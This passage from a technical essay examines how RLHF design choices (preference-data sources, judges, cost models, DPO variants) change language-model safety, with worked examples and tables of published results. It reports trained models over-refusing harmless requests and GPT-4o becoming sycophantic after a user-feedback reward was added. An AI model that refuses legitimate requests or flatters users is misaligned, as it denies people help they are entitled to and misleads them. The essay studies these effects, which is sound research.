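Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that the demand for detail has no natural end. Exercise includes running, running includes sprinting, and a sprint can be 100 or 200 meters. If we had to know that all kinds of running have the same effect before asking about running, we could never ask about anything. They add that the details often don't matter. Blood pressure drugs work through quite different mechanisms, but patients generally benefit whichever one they take. By the same reasoning, every training run differs from every other in many ways, and most of the differences are surely trivial.

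They are right that complete precision is impossible, and Hernán agrees. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook he wrote with James Robins, says that nobody needs to specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around a park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though later research could prove the experts wrong. Researchers can therefore avoid an endless regress by adding detail only until the evidence suggests that the remaining differences don't matter, and reopening the question if new evidence appears. The blood pressure example supports this view, since doctors had to study what happened to patients to learn that different drugs bring similar benefits.

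The evidence also has to concern the outcome that the claim is about. *Causal Inference* notes that how a person became obese may affect the risk of a heart attack but not the chance of getting a job interview, if the employer sees only a photograph and a résumé. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), another textbook, likewise asks only that a treatment have "no ambiguity at least for the outcome of interest". For Tülu 3, the choice among several AI judges made little difference to average benchmark scores. That is a reason to ignore the choice among them when predicting average scores, but it doesn't show whether the choice affects sycophancy or resistance to jailbreaks.

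A study that finds no significant difference in safety between two versions of RLHF doesn't show that how they differ is irrelevant to safety, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect. It would be better for researchers to choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, perhaps two percentage points in attack success rate, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

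Pearl defends the obesity question differently. In his theory, the effect of obesity is what would happen if nature changed a person's body fat and nothing else, so the definition doesn't include diet or exercise. Even if he is right about obesity, the defense doesn't carry over to RLHF, because RLHF is a way to reach a state, not a state like obesity that can be reached in several ways. Pearl says that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", gives a range of values for its effect unless one adds assumptions. "Train the model with RLHF" is such an action, and in the invented example its effect is anywhere from 10 to 45 points.

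### Is an average over versions good enough?

For some decisions, the average across versions of a treatment is still the right number. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of surgery, where each surgeon is in effect a different version of the treatment. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know how patients fare on average. So does a health service choosing between surgery and radiation, because its best surgeon can't perform every operation. Some medical trials deliberately leave parts of the treatment unspecified so that the versions tested resemble ordinary practice.

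A buyer who knows only that a model was trained with RLHF is in a similar position to the patient, and the average is a reasonable forecast if the model resembles a random draw from those in the study. Developers, however, can choose which procedure to use. A skilled surgeon's time is scarce, but developers with the data and computing power can copy a published training recipe, so they have little reason to settle for the average of A and B when they could use A.

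The average also holds only for a particular mix of versions. VanderWeele and Hernán warn that even "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous, because its meaning depends on how people currently assign the versions. Common recipes for RLHF changed between 2022 and 2025, so a report of an average needs to include the date, the versions and their shares.

Averages become harder to interpret when researchers treat RLHF as a dose and ask what one more round does. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an estimate can be negative even when every component of the treatment has a positive effect. Suppose a model's refusal rate starts at 50%. One round of version A raises it to 95%, while each round of version B adds 10 points, so two rounds of B raise it to 70%. Comparing a model that had two rounds of B with one that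 had one round of A suggests that the second round lowered the refusal rate by 25 points, although every round raised it.

Caetano and colleagues found comparisons of this sort in real data on children's weekly hours of homework, music lessons, sports and similar activities. These comparisons had at least 30 to 40% of the weight in some estimates of how an extra hour affects children's skills. Estimates that excluded them were about twice as large.

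### The same version on different starting models

Even a complete description of the procedure may not determine its effect, because the effect also depends on the model it starts from. The closed-form optimum for the spyware prompt shows this. With a reward gap of one point and β at 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of declining by e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting model. The gain in percentage points varies a great deal:

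| Starting model declines | Optimum after RLHF | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 points |
| 30% | 76% | 46 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

In practice the difference could be larger or smaller, since a new starting model can also change the comparisons and the reward model.

Developers can also choose the version to suit the model, so the average depends on how they match the two. *Causal Inference* describes a medical parallel, in which two randomized trials of an operation have similar patients and identical protocols that don't specify how to match surgeons with patients. Almost nobody dies in the trial where experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, but many high-risk patients die in the trial where the hospital assigns surgeons without regard to risk. Similarly, two studies of RLHF could have equal shares of versions A and B and still find different effects if developers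 in one matched versions to models more carefully.

A study can also mistake a difference in training for an effect of model size. If most large models had version A and most small ones had version B, the study might conclude that RLHF works better on large models. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train each starting model with each version. With three starting models, four versions and three random seeds, that means 36 training runs, and the results are still most reliable for the models tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, similarly advises against generalizing beyond the tested checkpoints (saved copies of a model) when experiments alter the internal components linked to refusal.

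## How much does the source of the preference data change safety?

To measure the effect of preference data, Ivison and colleagues kept the starting model and the optimizer fixed and changed only the data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through SFT, and ran DPO on it with each of 14 data sets in turn. (UltraFeedback counts twice, because they tried two ways of scoring its answers.)

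Their safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier detects the toxic completions. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that look similar, and GPT-4 judges which requests the model refuses. The XSTest score falls if the model answers unsafe requests or refuses safe ones. Neither test uses jailbreaks. In the table, "synthetic" means that AI models generated the preference data.

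| Data set | Source of preferences | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 |
| StackExchange | Forum votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
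| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 91.9 | 43.4 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 91.5 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | People | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 90.5 | 46.2 |
| SHP-2 | Forum votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 as judge | Synthetic | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
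| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Twelve of the 14 data sets changed the safety score by less than three points, with seven raising it and five lowering it. The researchers report no range across random seeds, so differences of about a point may be chance. The number of pairs also made little difference. When the researchers cut HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs, the score was 93.4 instead of 93.1.

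Whether the judges were people or AI models is a poor predictor of the effect on safety. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both record human choices, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. The material the judges compared seems to matter more. For example, PRM800k pairs correct solutions to mathematics problems with incorrect ones, and training on it left safety almost unchanged.

The gains are small partly because Tülu 2 already scored 91.8 before DPO, which left room for at most 8.2 more points.

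### Why Chatbot Arena votes lowered the score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers to any prompts they choose, while the crowdworkers for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were asked specifically to judge harm. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024.

Ivison and colleagues infer from the low safety scores that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because they combine toxicity with refusals. A model that produced no toxic text on ToxiGen would still have a safety score of 58.1 if its XSTest score fell to about 16, which could happen if it stopped refusing unsafe requests. Both Arena models also gained more than six points on instruction following. A developer who compared only the instruction-following scores would have ranked the two Arena data sets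 third and fourth out of 14.

The votes themselves are better evidence. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena comparisons in which an automated moderation tool flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged answer in 50.9% of these comparisons and the other answer in 28.0%, and the rest were ties. Without the ties, which Ivison and colleagues removed before training, the flagged answer wins about 64% of the votes. The other answer was often a refusal, so many voters may simply have preferred to get an answer.

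*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal representation of text into interpretable features, to find which features predict the judges' choices in seven data sets. Users of Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the HH-RLHF annotators disliked them.

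*What's In My Human Feedback?* also reports that changing the labels on the harmful Arena examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This is the most direct evidence that the votes themselves reduce safety, because relabeling changes only the judgments, while two data sets usually differ in their prompts, answers and judges.

Harmful prompts may be only a small part of the Arena data. The moderation tool flagged 4.7% of the user prompts that *EvalTree* examined, though it probably missed many others. If the share was similar in the data that Ivison and colleagues used, votes on a small minority of prompts could account for much of the two falls, of 24.5 and 33.7 points.

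Chatbot Arena isn't representative of all human feedback. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which judges tended to reject the more toxic answers and refusals had little influence on their choices. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' replies to chatbots in two large collections of conversations. Users tended to praise models for going along with improper requests, and many of the praised exchanges were jailbreak attempts. But refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses and were about equally common whether the feedback was good or bad. A developer who trains on user feedback could therefore reward harmful compliance even if users seldom complain about refusals.

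### Where the prompts come from

With UltraFeedback, researchers can vary the prompts and answers while keeping the same judge, because GPT-4 rated all the answers. The answers came from 17 models, and the prompts came from several older collections. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 separately on parts of the data.

The strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. Safety was 90.1 with answers from the strongest group of models, 91.5 with the middle group and 90.4 with the weakest. The prompts mattered more. Safety ranged from 87.5 with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, to 92.2 with prompts from FalseQA, a set of questions based on false premises. That 4.7-point gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 12 data sets that didn't come from Chatbot Arena.

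The prompt subsets may also differ in size, which could affect the comparison. Still, the comparison suggests that describing preference data as "judged by GPT-4" leaves out something relevant to safety. It also fits the Arena results, since ShareGPT prompts come from ordinary users too.

### Human and AI judges on the same comparisons

Few experiments have given human and AI judges the same pairs of responses and then measured how safe the resulting models were. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained one reward model on the crowdworkers' original choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 against each reward model with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

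The AI judge saw both answers in a prompt that asked which was better. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, asked again with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Averaging over both orders reduced the effect of position, since language models can favor an answer because of where it appears. Because the researchers used probabilities, a close call could enter training as 60% to 40%, while a crowdworker's choice always counted as 100% to 0%.

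Human evaluators then rated each answer as harmless or harmful instead of comparing answers, because many were equally safe. The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time, compared with 76% after training on human judgments and 88% after training on AI judgments. Replacing the human judges with AI therefore halved the share of harmful answers, from 24% to 12%. The two sources were almost equal on helpfulness. Evaluators preferred the model trained on human judgments to the SFT model 64% of the time, and preferred the one trained on AI judgments to the SFT model 63% of the time.

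The result is surprising because the AI judge often disagreed with the crowdworkers. Even with the best prompt Lee and colleagues tried, it matched the crowdworkers' harmlessness choices only 72% of the time. If those choices were the right standard, training on labels that differ from them so often should have made the model worse. A likely explanation is that the crowdworkers were inconsistent. Even Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with them. A single AI judge with one set of instructions may apply a more consistent standard. The finer-grained labels could also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

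The 88% harmless rate also doesn't show how many harmless requests the safer model refused. Lee and colleagues measured helpfulness on a separate task with separately trained models, so the safer model might have achieved its rate partly by being unhelpful.

The AlpacaFarm rows in the table of 14 data sets offer a rougher comparison. Safety was 90.7 with human judges and 89.5 with GPT-4, a small difference in the opposite direction, although the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. AlpacaFarm covers general instructions, so AI judges may have an advantage only in comparisons specifically about harm.

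AI judges can also miss problems that people notice. *HRLAIF* (2024) tested training on AI feedback with Chinese-language prompts. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers more often in direct comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. When the developers made the AI judgments more reliable for certain kinds of prompts, satisfaction rose by 2.08%. These figures measure general answer quality, not safety specifically, but they show why a higher win rate isn't enough to validate a judge.

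As of 2026, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cites Lee and colleagues on how closely AI feedback can match human feedback. It treats the AI's preferences as a proxy for human ones, with biases that can carry over into the trained model. The 12-point advantage shows that changing the judge can change safety a good deal, but AI judges have improved greatly since PaLM 2, so it doesn't show how today's judges would compare with today's annotators.

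### The raters' working conditions

The audits of Arena votes measured what people chose, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a bias that nobody has yet measured. It suggests that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their choices might then validate distressed users more and refuse less when a user mentions suicide.

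A modest bias could survive in a large data set. Suppose raters are under strain in 20% of comparisons, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Across all comparisons, the preference for that answer shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. More data won't remove the shift, because the strain always moves choices in the same direction.

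In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 53% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the comforting one about 77% of the time. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative, so the calculation shows only what could happen.

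Shared working conditions would make such a bias harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. High agreement among raters wouldn't rule out the bias, since they might all have shifted in the same way.

The evidence that raters are under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little about the people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study with 200 prompts and three saved copies of Tülu 3 8B, taken after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. It would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, and it could detect whether GPT-4o, which judged the Tülu 3 pairs, passed on such a style. It couldn't show that the raters' condition had any effect. To show that,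 researchers would need companies' records of individual raters, or an experiment comparing judgments made with and without stress.

### Safer pairs and more refusals

Preference data that favors safety can also make a model refuse too much. For example, in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) first used SFT to teach a 7B Mistral model to reason about five written policies before answering. The policies covered hateful or violent content, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and being helpful and respectful.

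They then built preference pairs in a common way. The model generated several answers to each of 3,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a data set covering 14 areas of potential harm. ShieldGemma, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, scored the answers. The safest became the chosen answer and the least safe became the rejected one.

After DPO on pairs of this kind, safety reached 100%, but the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model didn't refuse (over-refusal accuracy) fell from 91.84% to 51.82%.

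The rejected answers seem to be the problem. The model was already safe on 96% of BeaverTails test prompts before DPO, so even the worst of several answers was usually acceptable. When another AI model graded the reasoning in the chosen and rejected answers, both followed the policies closely. A classifier can still rank two safe answers, and it may well score the more guarded one higher. DPO would then reward caution even when there was no risk of harm. Kumarage and colleagues describe the result as overfitting and don't directly test whether the rejected answers caused it.

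To address this, they made the rejected answers worse. A second model, which they call an "ear-whisperer", wrote misleading beliefs to put before the prompt, so that the first model would reason its way to a harmful answer. They used these answers as the rejected ones and the model's answers without interference as the chosen ones. DPO on these pairs raised safety from 96% to 97% on BeaverTails and from 86% to 94% on unsafe prompts from real conversations. Over-refusal accuracy fell to 80.67%, a much smaller loss than without this change, but the model still refused about 19% of the harmless requests, more than twice as many as before DPO.

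### Does mixing helpful and harmless data explain the trade-off?

As Bai and colleagues found in 2022, helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can conflict, so a mixture might pull the model in two directions.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, show how this works in DPO. They took a Llama 3 model that had already been through SFT and trained it with DPO on safety pairs from SafeRLHF, helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, or both. The harmless rate is the share of the model's answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepts. To measure helpfulness, an AI judge compared the models' answers to ordinary instructions, with the SFT model set at 50%.

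| Preference data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47% | 50% |
| Safety only | 90% | 36% |
| Helpfulness only | 38% | 77% |
| Both, mixed together | 56% | 71% |
| Safety first, then helpfulness | 57% | 72% |
| Helpfulness first, then safety | 75% | 62% |

Safety data alone raised the harmless rate by 44 points, far more than any data set achieved with Tülu 2, which was already safe by its own tests. Mixing in helpfulness data reduced the gain to about 9 points. When the same two data sets were used one after the other, training on safety last gave a harmless rate 18 points higher than training on it first. A developer who discloses the data but not the order therefore omits something that can change safety substantially.

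A conflict between the two kinds of data can explain these results, but not the over-refusal that Kumarage and colleagues found. They ranked their pairs by safety alone, so there were no helpfulness judgments to conflict with the safety judgments. The lack of helpfulness judgments may have contributed to the over-refusal, because nothing in the ranking rewarded the model for answering a harmless request.

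Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts are the root cause of the trade-off. When their model answered purely harmful requests, more than 30% of its answers got the lowest score for helpfulness, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't raise the best scores. With such prompts, a model can learn to be safe by repeating a standard refusal.

They solved this by combining a harmful request and a harmless one in a single prompt. In one example, the user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and then, in passing, how to make a bomb. A good answer helps with the first request and declines the second. For each pair of requests, they generated four versions of the combined prompt, sampled eight answers to each, and kept only versions that produced both safe and unsafe answers. They used the safe answer with the highest reward-model score as the chosen answer and the unsafe one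 with the lowest score as the rejected answer.

When they replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 examples of this kind and mixed them with the helpfulness data, the harmless rate reached 97% and the helpfulness win rate reached 79%. Both figures are higher than with the ordinary mixture, so at least part of the trade-off came from the choice of data. However, the tests leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind that Kumarage and colleagues' model refused almost half the time.

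## How much does the design of the reward model change safety?

Developers with identical preference data can still train different models, because they must decide how to combine judgments about helpfulness with judgments about harm. The simplest design gives each answer one score. Huang and colleagues describe such a score as a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w_H · r_H(x, y) + w_S · r_S(x, y)

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, with fixed weights. If instructions for writing spyware score 3 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and a refusal scores 1 on both, the two answers tie under equal weights. If helpfulness counts for slightly more, training favors the instructions. A developer who trains a single reward model on comparisons that mix helpfulness and safety doesn't choose the weights directly, because they depend on the data.

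### Keeping the two objectives apart

For Llama 2, Meta used a separate safety score in place of the helpfulness score in risky cases, rather than combining the two in a fixed sum. The conflict between safety and helpfulness is a reason to expect this design to help, but it doesn't show whether the design helps or by how much.

Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect. They compared plain DPO on mixed data with two variants, MODPO and MO-ODPO, which treat one goal as a constraint on the other instead of merging them. The harmless rate was 56% for plain DPO, 69% for MODPO and 95% for MO-ODPO. The helpfulness win rate was 71% for plain DPO, 75% for MODPO and 69% for MO-ODPO.

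MO-ODPO gained 39 points of harmlessness over plain DPO and lost 2 points of helpfulness. Training on prompts that combine a harmful and a harmless request did slightly better on harmlessness and about 10 points better on helpfulness, so changing the data and changing the objective both work. Neither result includes a measure of over-refusal.

Extra scores can also do damage, as when OpenAI added a reward based on user feedback to GPT-4o and the model became more sycophantic.

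### A reward with a limit on cost

The best-known design with separate scores is Safe RLHF, from the group that released the SafeRLHF data. It trains an ordinary reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a second model, the cost model, on judgments of harm. The cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful and also whether each one is safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives its loss, which in slightly different notation is:

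cost-model loss = −log σ( c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_s) ) − log σ( s_h · c(x, y_h) ) − log σ( s_s · c(x, y_s) )

The more harmful answer is y_h and the less harmful one is y_s. Each label s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

The policy then maximizes

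E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. PPO can't handle the limit directly, so the method replaces it with a price. The policy maximizes r − λc, and the training code raises λ, the Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In its simplest form the update is

new λ = max( 0, λ + α · (average cost − d) )

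with α as the step size. Suppose λ is 0.9 and d is 0. The spyware instructions have a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and declining has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The instructions are then worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 and declining is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the next policy update favors the instructions. If recent answers had an average cost of 0.4 and α is 0.5, λ rises to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1. Now the instructions are worth 1.9 and declining 2.1, and the following update favors declining.

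At any one moment, Safe RLHF uses a single reward, r − λc. It adjusts the weight λ during training, so the developer sets an allowed level of harm instead of guessing how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness.

The training code for *Safe RLHF* (2023) estimates the average cost with a moving average, which smooths out differences between batches. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which would weaken the KL penalty as λ rose. To prevent that, it puts half the penalty in the reward and half in the cost, which keeps the penalty's weight at β/2 for any λ.

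*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model that had been through SFT. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the scores from a cost model shifted toward safer values. This is weak evidence, because a policy trained to lower such scores may learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. The baseline was also Alpaca before RLHF, so the result doesn't show what a single combined reward would have achieved.

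The limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it despite rare but serious failures. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that change the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights.

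### Which part of the design does the work?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, changed two parts of Safe RLHF. Their cost model is a classifier, trained on 2,500 answers that people labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty:

average reward − λ · max( 0, average cost − d )

The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit. If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, a λ of 5 subtracts 0.5 from the objective and a λ of 30 subtracts 3.

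To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination, and people judged the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone added 6 points of safety and the classifier alone added 11, but together they added almost 30. A developer who tested only one of the changes would have underestimated how much it could add when combined with the other.

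However, the prompts came from the team's own evaluation set, which resembles the data used to train the classifier. On XSTest, an outside test, the gap is much smaller. By human judgment, the Safe RLHF model over-refused about 12% of the 250 harmless prompts and failed to refuse 10.5% of the 200 unsafe ones. For the new model, the figures were 10% and 4.5%.

The choice of judge matters here too. On 120 jailbreak prompts, Pandit and colleagues count 98 unsafe answers from the Safe RLHF model and 14 from their own model, but they scored the answers with their own classifier, which they had also used to train that model. When people compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, the new model won on harmlessness about 59% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

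#### How large should the penalty be?

Pandit and colleagues also compared two settings of λ. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks moved below the cost threshold. Fixing λ at 30 moved every answer into the safe region, but many of them received low helpfulness scores because the model had become too cautious with borderline requests.

They attribute the weaker result partly to the instability of a moving multiplier. The experiment can't show this, because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large as the multiplier. A run with λ fixed at 10, or with a multiplier that could rise to 30, would help separate the effect of instability from the effect of size.

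"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the fixed penalty will exceed the cost limit by at most ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −10, the required λ doubles. In practice the team uses a moderate λ and doesn't calculate R_max. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the cost model misses.

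#### What was wrong with the old cost model?

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labeled answers from the SafeRLHF data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on the same data wrongly flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. In their examples, the cost model gave high costs to harmless answers that contained words such as "unethical" or mentioned picking a lock.

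They blame the Bradley-Terry term. If judges keep marking one of two safe answers as slightly worse, the comparisons push its cost up while its safety label pushes it down. Five answers give ten possible pairs, and in their example the comparisons outweigh the label, leaving a safe answer with a cost of about 0.1, when any cost above zero means unsafe.

The example is less general than presented, because it holds the better answer's cost fixed at −0.9. If training can lower that cost too, both answers can end up below zero in the right order. The flaw can therefore occur in an imperfectly trained model, but using comparisons doesn't make it inevitable. The large number of false alarms could also mean that the boundary between safe and unsafe was in the wrong place, even if the model ranked the answers well. That would still matter for Safe RLHF, because its limit depends on the cost itself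 and not only on the ranking.

### Rules that a model grades

Another way to build a reward is to write down what a good answer looks like. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes OpenAI's method, which breaks this description down into propositions about an answer, such as that it contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request. A language model reads the answer and outputs yes or no for each proposition.

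Rules then turn the replies into a ranking. OpenAI has separate sets of rules for requests that call for a hard refusal, a safe refusal or an answer. Each set ranks answers as ideal, less good or unacceptable. So a refusal that scolds the user can rank below a polite one, while a classifier that measures only harm might give both the same score.

The rules for requests that the model should answer are directly relevant to over-refusal. They can define a refusal as the wrong response, which a ranking by harm alone, like the one Kumarage and colleagues used, cannot do.

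Rules don't remove the need for judgment, though. OpenAI's researchers had to revise the grading prompts repeatedly, and they found that the choice of grading model had a large effect. A description of a rule-based reward is therefore incomplete without the rules and the grading model.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce over-refusal. Its reward for answers to harmless prompts is the average of two scores. Skywork-Reward-V2, the open reward model used to train Rufus-Air, scores the quality of the answer. GPT-5-mini grades refusals on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, an answer that blocks even safe related requests or lectures the user. A scale like this can distinguish a partial answer with a useful alternative from a flat refusal.

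### Safety labels inside the DPO loss

A developer who uses DPO and wants to treat safety differently has to change the pairs or the loss. SafeDPO, a method from 2025, does both. If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It then adds a margin to the loss:

SafeDPO loss = −log σ( g − Δ · (h_l − h_w) )

Here g is the difference between the two β-weighted log ratios in DPO's loss. The label h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so the margin Δ applies only when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

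Swapping pairs corrects mistakes and also changes the optimal policy. In the spyware example, SafeDPO reverses the 27% of judgments that favor the instructions, which moves the optimum from a 65% chance of declining to always declining. How close the model gets to that policy then depends largely on when training stops.

The margin Δ makes each step larger. In DPO, the weight of a pair in an update is σ(−g), which is 0.27 when g is 1. For the same pair, a margin of 1 raises the weight to σ(0), or 0.50, so training still makes large updates on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a successor, objects that the margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the constrained objective.

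In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared DPO, SafeDPO and a new method, Suan, on eight open base models of between 7B and 12B parameters. They gave each model the same SFT, then trained it on about 27,000 examples from SafeRLHF. HarmBench contains harmful requests, while OR-Bench and the safe part of XSTest measure over-refusal. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The figures are averages over the eight models.

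| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa found SafeDPO no safer than plain DPO on HarmBench, but they also used the safety labels to build the preference pairs for plain DPO. Once the pairs reflect safety, SafeDPO's loss seems to add little protection.

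SafeDPO refused fewer harmless requests, but its answers were much worse. On four of the eight models, it scored lower on helpfulness than the pretrained model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions. A poor answer doesn't count as a refusal, so part of the apparent drop in over-refusal may come from lower quality. A garbled answer to a harmful request may also be counted as safe.

Suan's loss uses no safety labels and changes the margin in the opposite direction, so that pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 1, the weight is σ(−2), or 0.12. Suan measures the gap from the policy's probabilities, without the reference model or β. A separate term pulls the probabilities of both answers back toward the reference model. Suan produces more than twice as many harmful answers as DPO but far less over-refusal.

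The comparison somewhat favors Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings, using XSTest and AlpacaEval among other tests, but ran DPO and SafeDPO with the settings from those methods' original papers. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since over-refusal on OR-Bench was lower with Suan than with DPO for all eight models, usually by more than 25 points. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave jailbreaks to future work.

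Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also think that DPO overfits on safety data, but they attribute this to the model understanding one answer in a pair better than the other, an imbalance they say makes it less safe. Their method compensates by adjusting how strongly training acts on each answer, and they report better safety with competitive general ability.

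### Does a better reward model make a safer policy?

All these designs depend on accurate scores or labels, so one might expect a more accurate reward model to produce a safer policy. Ivison and colleagues trained 13B and 70B reward models, each either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of data sets that included HH-RLHF, and tested them with Tülu 2 13B.

RewardBench tests a reward model directly by checking whether it scores the better answer in each pair higher, so guessing would get about 50%. The XSTest column gives the results when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues give separate safety scores after PPO only for the reward models trained on UltraFeedback.

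| Reward model | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, safety | XSTest, best of 16 | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 52.2 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 63.7 | 86.3 | 91.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | – |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 83.3 | 85.6 | – |

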